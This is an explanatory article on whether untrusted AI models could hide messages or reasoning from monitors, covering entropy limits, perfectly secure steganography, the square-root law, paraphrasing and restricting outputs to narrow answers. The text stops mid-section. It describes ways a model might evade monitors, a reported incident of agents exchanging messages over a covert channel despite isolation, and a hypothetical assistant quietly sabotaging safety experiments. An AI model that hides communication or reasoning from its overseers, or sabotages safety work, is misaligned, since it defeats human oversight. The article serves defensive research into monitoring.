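# Hidden signalling in AI answers and in monitored agent trajectories

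## Hidden signals in answers and in agent trajectories

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in text, images or other data so that only the intended reader notices it. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. AI safety researchers study whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, could hide messages in the text they write. They worry about untrusted models, which are capable AI systems whose developers cannot rule out that the systems are working against them. Text from such a model might contain a hidden message even if it looks ordinary to everyone who checks it.

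How much information a hidden signal could carry depends partly on how much the model is allowed to write. A developer can restrict a model to one short answer, or let it work for hours as an agent and leave a long record. A short answer has less room for a hidden signal, but the model also gets less work done and the developer has less to inspect, so it is not obvious that the restriction is worthwhile.

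### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, presented the standard model of the problem at a conference in 1983 and published it the following year. In this model, two accomplices in a crime are about to be locked in cells far apart. They may exchange messages, but only through the warden's couriers, and the warden insists on reading everything. He allows the exchange partly because he hopes to trick one of the prisoners with a forged message. The prisoners accept these terms because they want to plan an escape, so they have to communicate the plan in messages that seem harmless to the warden.

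Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traced the idea to schemes for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. In these schemes, the host country wants to read the messages it handles, to be sure that they contain only what the parties agreed, and the receiver wants proof that the host has not forged them. Simmons showed that part of the space used for this proof could carry a covert message instead, and that the host could still check the contents and find exactly what it expected. More generally, when a checker would accept either of two versions of a message, the choice between them can convey extra information to a prepared receiver. Ordinary prose offers many such choices. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, consider a language model that stores information in its choice of a word or phrase when several would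 suit the user equally well.

In the AI version, the untrusted model is the prisoner who writes, and the warden is the monitor, a person or a trusted model that reads output to look for misbehaviour. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call the three parties Sender, Receiver and Auditor. The analogy is imperfect. The prisoners could agree on a code before their arrest, but a model and its recipient may never have had the chance. Two copies of one model, however, share the same training and might arrive at the same convention without communicating. The recipient can also be the sender itself, reading its own text a few paragraphs later.

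A warden can alter messages as well as read them. During the Second World War, a US postal censor changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram about someone's father, and the recipient replied asking whether he was dead or deceased. The modern counterpart is a paraphraser, a trusted and usually weaker model that rewords text while keeping its meaning.

### One question, three forms of reply

Suppose an AI company has eight candidate safety experiments and enough computing time for one. It asks an AI research assistant which to run. The assistant could reply with a number from 1 to 8, or write a one-page memo that recommends an experiment and gives reasons. It could also take on the whole job, using 300 steps to read earlier results, write code, launch the experiment and fix what breaks.

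The number and the memo both go through an answer channel, which is the text a model returns to a question when nothing else leaves the system. The 300-step run produces a trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, messages, tool calls (the commands it uses to operate other software) and the results of those calls. Much of the interest in trajectories is in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

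An AI research assistant warrants particular distrust because its work affects the safety of later models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in this role, using simulated tasks that gave each model opportunities to do safety research badly on purpose. They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but all those that people checked were false alarms. This is only partly reassuring. Souly and colleagues note that a model inclined to sabotage might hold back until it was highly confident of escaping notice. A cautious developer would therefore want an arrangement that stays safe even if the assistant is hostile.

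One such arrangement, proposed before today's language models existed, is to limit the system to answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system an "Oracle" and warns that it could still act on the world through its answers, because a sufficiently skilled system could talk its readers into giving it more control. One remedy the paper proposes is to let the Oracle choose only from a list of answers that people already believe to be safe.

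One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples resembles the eight experiments. A funder gives the Oracle a list of research projects and asks which is most likely to succeed. The funder then backs that project and another drawn at random, and rewards the Oracle according to how much better the Oracle's choice did than the random one. Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with manipulation of the reader rather than secret messages to someone else, but a fixed list restricts both. A choice among eight permitted replies can carry at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no choices.

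A developer who limits an assistant to naming a number gives up most of its usefulness. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 that retrain other models to remove one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across ten faults, the agents' best methods reduced the fault significantly, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. A system that could only name a number could not have developed these methods, though it might have picked a good one from somebody else's list.

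A trajectory also gives the monitor far more evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute, rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal that monitors currently have. It describes watching actions alone as a minimum, but not enough. By comparison, a monitor can learn almost nothing from the reply "5" about why the model chose it.

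However, monitors do not always get the whole record. Souly and colleagues had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. The record can also be hard to review because of its length. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's account of a hacking incident at OpenAI, draws on about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

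### Who could receive a hidden signal

An untrusted model has three possible receivers, compared with one in the prison, and the setting largely determines which it can reach.

The recipient may be a person or another AI outside the system. METR found that during the OpenAI incident, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the company had intended to isolate them from one another. They used a covert channel, which is any path that carries information its designers did not mean it to carry. The channel did not depend on steganography, because agents with a private path can write to each other plainly.

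The recipient may instead be a later instance of the same model. When the company starts its assistant afresh tomorrow, the new instance has nothing from today's session except what a person or program gives it to read. In current systems that material is mostly text, which Taylor and colleagues say helps oversight because people can read stored memories and messages between systems. However, tomorrow's instance can also read wording that today's instance chose.

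Finally, the model can leave signals for its own later steps. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the text so far. Anything it writes at step 40 of a run is therefore available at step 200, provided the text is still in its input. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) describe this as a model passing information to its "future self", and they distinguish it from communication between models.

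| Recipient | Single short answer | Long trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Outside person or another AI | Yes, if the recipient sees the answer or the experiment that follows from it | Yes, through messages, code, files and tool calls |
| Later instance of the same model | Only if someone puts the answer into its input | Yes, if it reads notes, code or logs from the run |
| The model's own later steps | No, because no text follows | Yes, because later steps read the earlier ones |

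A model that gives only one short answer has no later text in which to use a hidden note. In a longer answer, such as a one-page memo, the last paragraph can build on a note hidden in the first. If the company asks follow-up questions in the same conversation, the model can use notes hidden in its earlier answers. A chain of thought written before the answer can also serve as a scratchpad, even if the company deletes it and passes on only the answer.

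### Three kinds of hiding

In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has in innocuous text. For example, an assistant that has come across the date of a surprise audit might write a normal memo about the eight experiments, phrased so that a reader who knows what to look for can recover the date. The model uses the memo only to pass on the date, not to work anything out.

Encoded reasoning is reasoning in a form people cannot read, whether or not it looks innocuous. The assistant might compare the eight experiments in a private shorthand that looks like gibberish in its chain of thought, and then act on the result. A monitor would immediately detect that something was odd, but not what the model had concluded or why.

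Steganographic reasoning is more demanding. The model works through a hidden problem inside text that seems to be about something else, and it uses that text to compute. The assistant's chain of thought might read as a sensible discussion of costs and sample sizes, while the same sentences keep track of a multi-step plan for weakening a safety test. If someone replaced those sentences with others of the same apparent meaning, the model could lose its place in the plan. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, divides the task into two skills that the model has to use together, computing an intermediate result and embedding it in a coherent text on an unrelated subject. According to Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, meaning one in actual use rather than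 one trained for an experiment.

The literature does not use these labels consistently. Roger and Greenblatt define encoded reasoning as a use of steganography. Karpov applies the term to both open ciphers and concealed reasoning. Schulz and colleagues distinguish encoded reasoning from steganographic reasoning, and reserve "encoded" for text that is illegible and not made to look innocent. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as synonyms. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* proposes a vocabulary that grew out of conversations in which safety researchers noticed they were misunderstanding each other. It divides encoded reasoning into steganography and "linguistic drift", in which a model slides into clipped sentences, mixed languages or invented words. It also asks people to stop calling the drift steganography.

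These differences in definition affect what a result appears to show. Skaf and colleagues trained a small model to keep track of a series of coin flips and penalised it for writing the words "Heads" and "Tails". The model replaced the words with arbitrary letters and kept reasoning as before. Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic because their definition requires only that the given monitor fail to detect the reasoning and that the model use the text to solve the task. Their monitor was a simple filter for forbidden strings, and it did not catch the letters. Under the definition that Schulz and colleagues use, the same behaviour is encoded reasoning, because the text does not appear to be about anything other than coin flips. The different definitions explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers' titles, one stating that models can learn steganographic reasoning and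 the other that they find it hard.

The stricter definitions separate the three forms of reply fairly clearly in the eight experiments. A bare number can carry at most a very short message to somebody else, because the model writes no later text in which it could use that message to reason. The memo can carry a longer message and perhaps a little hidden reasoning within its text. Only the 300-step run has plenty of room for all three kinds of hiding.

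None of this covers reasoning that the model never writes down. A model can do some of its reasoning in the internal computation that produces each token, which leaves nothing in the text to decode. Skaf and colleagues call this internalised reasoning. If the assistant concluded in this way that experiment 5 was the least likely to expose a flaw in a later model, it could answer "5" without needing a hidden message or an accomplice. The harm would come from the company acting on that advice.

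## How many bits text can hide, in theory

### Entropy as a ceiling

The three-bit limit on a choice among eight replies follows from a general rule about entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify which output a source produces. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no question is enough to find out how it landed. Eight equally likely options have an entropy of three bits, because three such questions, each halving the remaining options, are enough to identify one.

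Entropy is lower when some options are more likely than others. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a rare outcome carries more than a common one. Entropy is the average information over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: H = −Σ p log₂ p. Suppose an honest assistant, asked about the eight experiments, would name experiment 5 nine times in ten and otherwise choose among the other seven with equal probability. Its answer has an entropy of about 0.75 bits. If the question allowed only one answer, the entropy would be zero.

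A text cannot reliably carry a hidden message with more bits than the text's entropy. The receiver decodes the message using the text and any key the two parties already share, so with a given key, different messages must produce different texts. The texts must therefore vary at least as much as the messages. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, derive the bound from Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, under which nobody can compress a random message into fewer bits, on average, than its entropy. If a text with three bits of entropy could deliver a random ten-bit message, it would be a compressed copy of the kind the theorem rules out.

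This bound uses the entropy of the texts the untrusted model sends, which may differ from the entropy of an honest model's texts. If nobody knows how often an honest assistant would pick experiment 5, the untrusted model can spread its answers evenly and use all three bits. If it has to match the honest assistant's frequencies, it can send only 0.75 bits per answer on average. A firmer limit is that when the monitor accepts N different outputs, one output carries at most log₂ N bits, whatever the sender's method. If the question allows only one answer, N = 1 and the answer can carry no hidden bits.

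The count has to include everything the receiver can observe. An assistant that can give one of eight answers or decline to answer has nine possible outputs, or 3.17 bits. If the receiver can see how long the reply took, the delay is another channel. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this channel by assumption.

Ordinary prose also contains many tokens where the model has only one option. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, had a small open model, Llama 2 7B, write 2,200 responses to a prompt for a humorous story in the style of a Shakespeare play. They recorded the model's probabilities at about a million tokens, after the usual discarding of the least likely options. The average entropy was about 1.15 bits per token. At about 40% of tokens only one option remained, so those tokens could not carry hidden information unless the text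 departed from what the model would normally write.

### Matching normal text

A hidden message also has to escape notice. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that does not depend on how clever the monitor is. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, set it out as follows. Let C be the probability distribution of normal text, or "covertext", and let S be the distribution of the text that the sender produces when hiding messages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

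KL(C, S) = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible text x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A system is ε-secure if the divergence is less than ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The definition concerns how often each text appears, so a sender can fail it even if every message looks innocent. Suppose an honest assistant would name experiment 5 nine times in ten, while an untrusted one names each of the eight experiments equally often. The divergence is 2.25 bits per answer. If the company asks the same question in ten separate sessions, the chance of getting experiment 5 three times or fewer is about 1 in 110,000 with the honest assistant and 97% with the untrusted one.

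A perfectly secure sender would also name experiment 5 nine times in ten. No statistical test could then tell it from an honest assistant, however many answers the company collected. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) explains that when the divergence is small, a monitor cannot keep both its false alarms and its missed messages rare, and that at zero divergence it can do no better than guess.

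Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a sender can communicate with perfect security using any covertext distribution that the sender knows exactly. Earlier constructions achieved this only for covertext with special structure, such as uniformly random strings. The proof uses a coupling, which links two random quantities without changing the frequencies of either. For example, two fair coins could be linked so that they always land alike. Each still lands heads half the time, but anyone who sees one knows how the other fell. In steganography, the linked quantities are the normal text and the encrypted message, which looks like random bits to anyone without the key. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that a hiding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from such a coupling.

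They also showed that the perfectly secure procedures that carry the most information are those with the smallest joint entropy H(X, S), where X is the encrypted message and S is the text. The information that S gives about X is H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S), and perfect security fixes the first two terms. Finding the minimum exactly is computationally intractable in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of it.

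Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method by sending random 80-bit messages through GPT-2, an early language model, and through models that generate speech and images. The divergence was no larger than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. Three earlier methods diverged by many orders of magnitude more on these models and generally carried fewer bits per token. However, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' method makes some decoding errors and is too slow to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary.

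Other results suggest that a capable sender could get close to the entropy ceiling. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that, for sources with limited memory, the number of hidden bits approaches the entropy of the covertext as the text gets longer. Rinberg and colleagues report that steganographic schemes built on language models can hide nearly as many bits as the entropy of the response, if nobody alters the text in transit.

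Real monitors have limited computing power, which makes hiding easier. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, defines security against such monitors and shows that this security requires the ability to sample normal text and the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most cryptography. Rinberg and colleagues restate a related theorem that if basic cryptography works, then for any efficient test a monitor might apply to the text, some hiding scheme will pass it almost as often as honest text does. That scheme may need an impractical amount of computation, but the theorem still rules out a practical detector that works against every possible scheme by reading the text alone.

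### Why a language model may be such a sender

The proof of perfect security assumes that the sender knows the exact probability of every normal text. Nobody has a formula for the probability of each possible photograph, so the same assumption is unrealistic for someone who hides messages in photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that people are therefore unlikely ever to build perfectly secure systems for complex covers such as digital media.

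A sender can do without the formula by collecting examples of normal text until one happens to fit the message. But Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that if a sender can only draw samples, the number needed grows exponentially with the hidden bits per document. If each extra bit doubles the number, ten bits take about a thousand samples and twenty bits about a million.

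A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, and the normal text it has to imitate is its own. Anyone who runs the model therefore knows the probability distribution of normal text, which the proof requires.

The model itself may be unable to use this knowledge. Normally, the model supplies the probabilities and separate software draws a token at random. The schemes that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested take over this drawing step. A model acting only through its weights (the numbers that training sets) does not control the draw, and can influence the result only by making one token much more probable than the others. The sender in the proof is more like an intruder who has taken over the company's servers, the threat that Rinberg and colleagues consider, than like a scheming model.

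Anwar and colleagues point out that Cachin's definition needs a reference distribution of innocent text, and that nobody has one for a model's reasoning. To collect examples of innocent reasoning, a company would first have to know which examples were innocent. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models that one model's text may be a poor standard for another's. If the company has only seen text from its untrusted assistant, it has no baseline to measure divergence from. The assistant might then escape detection with a method that is far from perfectly secure.

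A narrow answer makes this problem easier but does not remove it. With eight possible replies, the company can ask a trusted model the same question many times and estimate how often each reply should appear. It cannot do this for every possible one-page memo. Even with eight replies, a more capable assistant could have good reasons to disagree with the trusted model, so a difference between them would not prove that the assistant was signalling.

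### Meaning and wording

Some of a text's entropy comes from what it says and some from how it says it. If each text has one definite meaning, the total divides exactly:

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning).

The last term is the average entropy that remains in the wording once the meaning is fixed. Suppose a memo can recommend any of eight experiments, all equally likely, and can express each recommendation in four equally likely ways. The 32 possible memos give five bits of entropy, three from the recommendation and two from the wording.

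A perfect paraphraser chooses its wording without regard to the original, so it removes the two bits carried by the wording and leaves the three carried by the meaning. It cannot remove any of those three bits without changing the recommendation, which would make the memo useless.

The line between meaning and wording is partly a matter of judgement. The order of reasons in a memo may be a matter of style, or it may show which reason matters most. Roger and Greenblatt describe choices that a paraphraser has to preserve because it cannot safely change them. When a model illustrates an abstract idea, its choice of example may carry a signal, and a weaker paraphraser may be unable to find another that works as well. In code, the order of two function calls might carry a signal, but swapping them could break the program. They also mention a large prime number in a cryptographic program, which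 the paraphraser might find suspicious but be unable to replace.

These examples matter more for agents than for written advice, because an agent's trajectory contains commands, file names and code, where a small change of wording can change what happens. A real paraphraser therefore leaves the entropy of the meaning and of any wording it can't safely change.

An assistant usually gives up more by signalling through meaning than through wording. When two phrasings are equally good, it can signal by choosing between them without giving anything up. If it signals through its choice of experiment, it must sometimes recommend a worse one, and a run of poor recommendations may attract attention. It avoids this problem when two experiments are about equally promising. A company that wants to know how much an assistant could signal without loss should therefore count the near ties among the assistant's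 options.

### The eight experiments in bits

The entropy of the memo is harder to calculate than that of the number, because nobody can list every memo the assistant might write. Researchers can estimate it by having a model write answers and adding up the entropy at each token. Roger and Greenblatt did this for Llama-2-7B-Chat in their 2023 study of paraphrasing. Its answers to a varied set of instructions averaged 1,274 bytes and 783 bits of entropy, or about 0.61 bits per byte. Its answers to mathematics questions were shorter, averaging 807 bytes and 521 bits, with a similar density.

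The following ceilings apply if the assistant's memo resembles an average answer to the varied instructions and each of the agent's 300 steps produces 1,000 bytes of text with the same density.

| What the receiver sees | Calculation | Most it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among eight experiments | log₂ 8 | 3 bits |
| One memo of 1,274 bytes | Measured average | About 783 bits |
| The text of a 300-step run | 300,000 bytes × 783/1,274 | About 184,000 bits |
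| 300 free choices between two actions | 300 × log₂ 2 | 300 bits |
| 1,000 choices among eight options | 1,000 × log₂ 8 | 3,000 bits |

The 300 two-way choices stand for points in the run where either of two actions would work equally well, such as when the agent chooses which of two result files to read first. They add 300 bits carried by meaning, which would survive even if a perfect paraphraser replaced all of the wording. A real run would probably offer more freedom, since agents often have more than two reasonable next actions.

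Specifying the date of a surprise audit within a year takes about 8.5 bits. One choice among eight experiments could narrow the date to about six and a half weeks, and three such choices could identify it exactly. The memo has room for about 90 such dates. The text of the 300-step run could in theory hold 23 kilobytes, or nearly 4,000 words of plain English.

The figures for the memo and the run are rough. Gaure and colleagues measured 1.15 bits per token on a model of the same family and size. At around four bytes per token, that is about 0.3 bits per byte, half the density in the table, and it would reduce the total for the run to about 86,000 bits. Part of the difference may arise because they discarded unlikely tokens. Current models could differ from both measurements. The gap between three bits and tens of thousands is still far larger than these uncertainties.

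The last row of the table shows that narrow answers can still hide many bits if a company asks enough questions. The total is the number of questions multiplied by log₂ of the number of options, so the number of questions matters as much as the width of each answer. Cutting the options from eight to four reduces the total for 1,000 questions from 3,000 bits to 2,000, while asking half as many questions reduces it to 1,500. Replacing one memo with 1,000 multiple-choice questions would nearly quadruple the maximum number of hidden bits, although it would also remove the wording, which is the easiest part for the sender to use.

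The 3,000 bits are useful only to a receiver who sees the answers together and knows their order. The assistant also needs a record of which parts of the message it has already sent, which it may not have if it starts afresh for each question. Shuffling the questions or sending the answers to different people would make the message harder to convey without changing the number of bits in each answer.

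### The square-root law

These ceilings all grow in proportion to the length of the record. But a longer record also gives the monitor more evidence, which slows the growth for an imperfect sender. Ker summarises this as a square-root law, in which the amount a sender can hide securely grows in proportion to the square root of the space available, so a record 100 times as long can safely hide only ten times as much.

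The law comes from the statistics of repeated choices. Suppose an agent's record contains 10,000 choices between two equally good options, and an honest agent picks each option half the time. Chance alone will make the total for either option vary by about 50 around the expected 5,000. Now suppose an untrusted agent hides a message using an imperfect method, so that the choices carrying the message go one way 60% of the time. If it uses 1,000 of the 10,000 choices, it shifts the expected total by 100, which is twice the usual variation and enough to look odd, but not enough to prove anything.

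Now suppose the record contains a million choices. The usual variation rises only to 500, because random fluctuations partly cancel. An agent that still used a tenth of its choices would shift the total by 10,000, or 20 times the usual variation, and the monitor could be practically certain. To keep the shift at twice the usual variation, the agent can use only 10,000 choices, which is ten times as many as before in a record 100 times as long.

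Ker proves the general statement for a cover made of n independent two-way choices, of which the sender uses about m. As n grows, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n, and every detector becomes unreliable if m grows more slowly. Ker and other researchers extended the theorem to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, and tests on image steganography followed the same pattern.

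The 300-step run has about 235 times as much text as the memo, but if the law held for both, an imperfect sender could hide only about 15 times as much in it at the same risk of detection. The law does not give the absolute amount for either, because that depends on how far the sender's method distorts each choice. Ker notes that the relevant constant is computationally very difficult to estimate even for images.

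The square-root law still applies when the record is split into short answers, if the monitor combines its evidence. Ker considers a sender who spreads one message over many separate objects and a monitor who pools the evidence from all of them. Under mild conditions, the total amount the sender can hide still follows a square-root law. Pooling the evidence well was an unsolved practical problem when Ker reviewed the field in 2010. A company that judged each of 1,000 answers separately and then threw its records away would lose the law's protection.

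The monitor may not need to examine every answer. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages contain hidden content, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The calculation does not cover recognising such a message, which they address in their experiments on replaying a model's output.

Gaure and colleagues used an imperfect method to hide random bits in text from a language model, then tested whether the chosen tokens were, on average, as improbable as they should have been. Detection became more likely as they hid more bits per token and as they examined more tokens. Across about a million tokens, the test results began to look normal only when the hidden rate fell below 0.5 bits per token, less than half of the 1.15 bits available, and faint traces remained even at 0.46.

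The test by Gaure and colleagues assumes that the monitor knows exactly which model wrote the text and with what settings. They consider this generous to the monitor because they have in mind people evading censorship, but an AI company watching its own model does have this information. The test checks whether tokens fit the model's probabilities, so it can detect interference with how tokens are sampled. It does not detect a message if training has led the model itself to assign high probability to the tokens that carry it, because those tokens fit the probabilities.

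### When the law fails

The square-root law does not apply to a perfectly secure sender. Its capacity grows in direct proportion to the length of the record, because a longer record gives the monitor no more evidence against it. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes this to the sender's ability to write the covertext. A language model composes its text from the beginning, unlike someone altering a finished photograph, who has to work around what is already there.

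Researchers disagree about how far to trust the square root law. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because other reasonable models of steganography allow capacity to grow in proportion to length. It attributes the disagreement to different views about which steganographic methods are realistic. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) still defends the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

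For language models, the answer probably depends on who hides the message. A program that controls token sampling and has access to the model's probabilities could come close to perfect security, so the law would offer little protection against it. A model that has to hide messages through its own imprecise writing habits looks more like Ker's imperfect sender. Even then, the monitor benefits only if it knows what normal text looks like. In the example of the million choices, the monitor knew that an honest agent goes each way half the time. Without that knowledge, it could not have recognised a total of 510,000 as suspicious.

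Ker shows that a sender can reach the limit set by the square root law only if the secret shared with the receiver grows at least in proportion to the message. If the secret is much shorter, a sufficiently accurate detector exists even when the message grows no faster than the square root of the record. Two copies of a model could draw a long enough secret from the weights they share. The company also has those weights, so the secret is safe from it only as long as nobody can find the convention inside them.

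### Capacity and ability

None of these results shows that a model can use this capacity. The schemes in the proofs and tests are human-written programs that can run long calculations between words, and their users agree on a key in advance. Roger and Greenblatt note that a model has none of these advantages by default, so estimates based on human-written schemes may be too high. They add that the estimates could also be too low, because an advanced model with long training might find signals in irregularities of language that people have not noticed.

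The entropy bound holds in either case, because it does not depend on the sender's skill, but it is most informative when it is small. If an answer can carry only three bits, a company need only consider what three bits could do, however capable the assistant is. A bound of 184,000 bits for a run rules out very little, so the company has to find out what its model can actually do. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier experiments found that current models can reason in simple codes when told to, but do worse as the text they have to produce becomes more complex. Whether a model would hide anything without being told to depends on its motives and training, which entropy does not measure.

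## Design arguments for and against narrow answers

### The confinement problem

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might secretly pass the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can see the bad results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson calls preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

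Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Others are side effects. For example, the program could vary its load on the computer, and a second program could read the message from changes in the machine's speed. A suitable code will get the message through the noise however faint the signal, though perhaps very slowly. The program could also encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form could cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but notes that cutting it to zero would take much more.

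The bill resembles an AI's answer because the customer cannot simply forbid it. Lampson's remedy is "masking", in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. The owner publishes a price list, the customer works out the total, and the program can only accept or refuse the job. An answer can't be masked completely, since a customer who could work it out would have no need to ask. For side effects such as machine load, Lampson also mentions limiting how much the channel can carry, a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage. Narrow answers similarly limit how much an answer can carry.

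### Bandwidth thresholds

The US Department of Defense (1985) gave figures for tolerable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that handle classified material. It considered a covert channel's rate high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It did not seem right to the department to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output.

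The Department wanted systems to be able, where possible, to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. It judged channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. Many were so deeply built into a system's design that removing them would be expensive or would slow the system for legitimate users. Steven Lipner had similarly concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

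By these standards, a multiple-choice answer is extremely narrow. A channel running at one bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day. A company that asks its assistant to choose among eight experiments once a day allows three bits a day, nearly 30,000 times less. The one-bit-per-second channel would need about 13 minutes to carry as much as the one-page memo could hide, and a little over two days to carry as much as the text of the 300-step run could hide.

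The comparison has limits, because the Department was worried about the disclosure of classified data, where the damage usually grows with the amount disclosed. The damage from a hidden instruction to act does not grow with the length of the message in the same way.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke make much harsher assumptions than the Department did. They assume that their question-answering system, the Oracle, is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything else, and that at least one possible output would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle prevents that output by combining the fixed list of safe answers with a particular way of rewarding the system.

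Designers who need more general answers can estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit any message shorter than K. Nobody knows how to measure K for a system far more capable than its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that designers who are unsure may have to settle for a much smaller list than they would like.

The reward is "episodic", meaning that the Oracle tries to maximise only the score for its next answer. This is meant to stop it from planning a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Each episode ends once the company has acted on the answer and scored it.

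The score gives the Oracle a reason to be useful as well as safe. In one example, it picks the company whose shares will do best over the next week, and its reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of options and r(o) is the rank that the chosen option turns out to have. With eight options, the best choice earns 1, the third best earns 5/7 and the worst earns 0.

Using several Oracles can undo the protection that short answers provide. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if the designers can check the first half and reward the first Oracle before consulting the second. But if the designers can judge only the complete answer, each Oracle could supply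 half of a dangerous message.

These protections depend on different assumptions. Software can enforce the list of permitted answers regardless of the Oracle's goals, by rejecting everything else. The episodic reward works only if training has produced a system that optimizes only for its next score, and the developers of an untrusted model can't assume that. They can rely on the list, but they need another way to stop a series of permitted answers from combining into a hidden message.

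### What each restriction removes

A fixed list of answers leaves the AI only the choice of option, but it does not control the delay before the answer. In the 2010 blog post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests putting a filter between the AI and its users. The filter accepts messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports the result exactly when the period ends, so the AI cannot signal through timing.

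A length cap gives the model fewer choices, but of the same kinds. The model still picks its own words, and it can choose how long its answer is, up to the cap, unless software pads every answer to the same length.

Fixed formats such as JSON, which arranges data in labelled fields that programs can read, remove choices about headings and arrangement. Trusted software can also rewrite the file to standardise the spacing and the order of the fields. But the model still chooses what to write inside a free-text field, so a large field for "reasons" can carry nearly as much hidden information as a memo.

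Rounding removes digits that the model may have no good reason to choose over others. If an assistant puts an experiment's chance of success at 0.7342, the last three digits probably mean little, so the model could change them without making its estimate noticeably worse. Canonical ordering removes the model's choice of how to order a list. If the assistant selects three experiments to run at once, their order has no meaning, and a program can sort them alphabetically. But if the order is a ranking, sorting would destroy part of the answer. Both measures are partial masking in Lampson's sense, because the company's software determines part of the output.

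The number of questions must be limited because the hidden bits in separate answers add up. The following table shows how far some example restrictions lower the ceiling. Where the text is free, the calculation uses the density measured for ordinary answers.

| Restriction | Example | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | One-page memo replaced by a choice among eight | About 783 bits | 3 bits |
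| Length cap | Memo of 1,274 bytes cut to 200 | About 783 bits | About 123 bits |
| Rounding | Probability given to one decimal place instead of four | 13.3 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Canonical ordering | Three experiments out of eight, sorted alphabetically | 8.4 bits | 5.8 bits |
| Fewer questions | 100 eight-way choices instead of 1,000 | 3,000 bits | 300 bits |

Removing memory between questions limits the information a model could hide in its answers, though it doesn't change the ceiling for any single answer. Lampson requires a confined program to be "memoryless", so that it cannot save data from one call and release it in another. For an AI assistant, this means using a fresh instance for every question, with no notes from earlier ones. Such an instance has only the information in its weights and the question, so it cannot reveal the date of a surprise audit, for example, if neither includes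 it.

### What format limits cost

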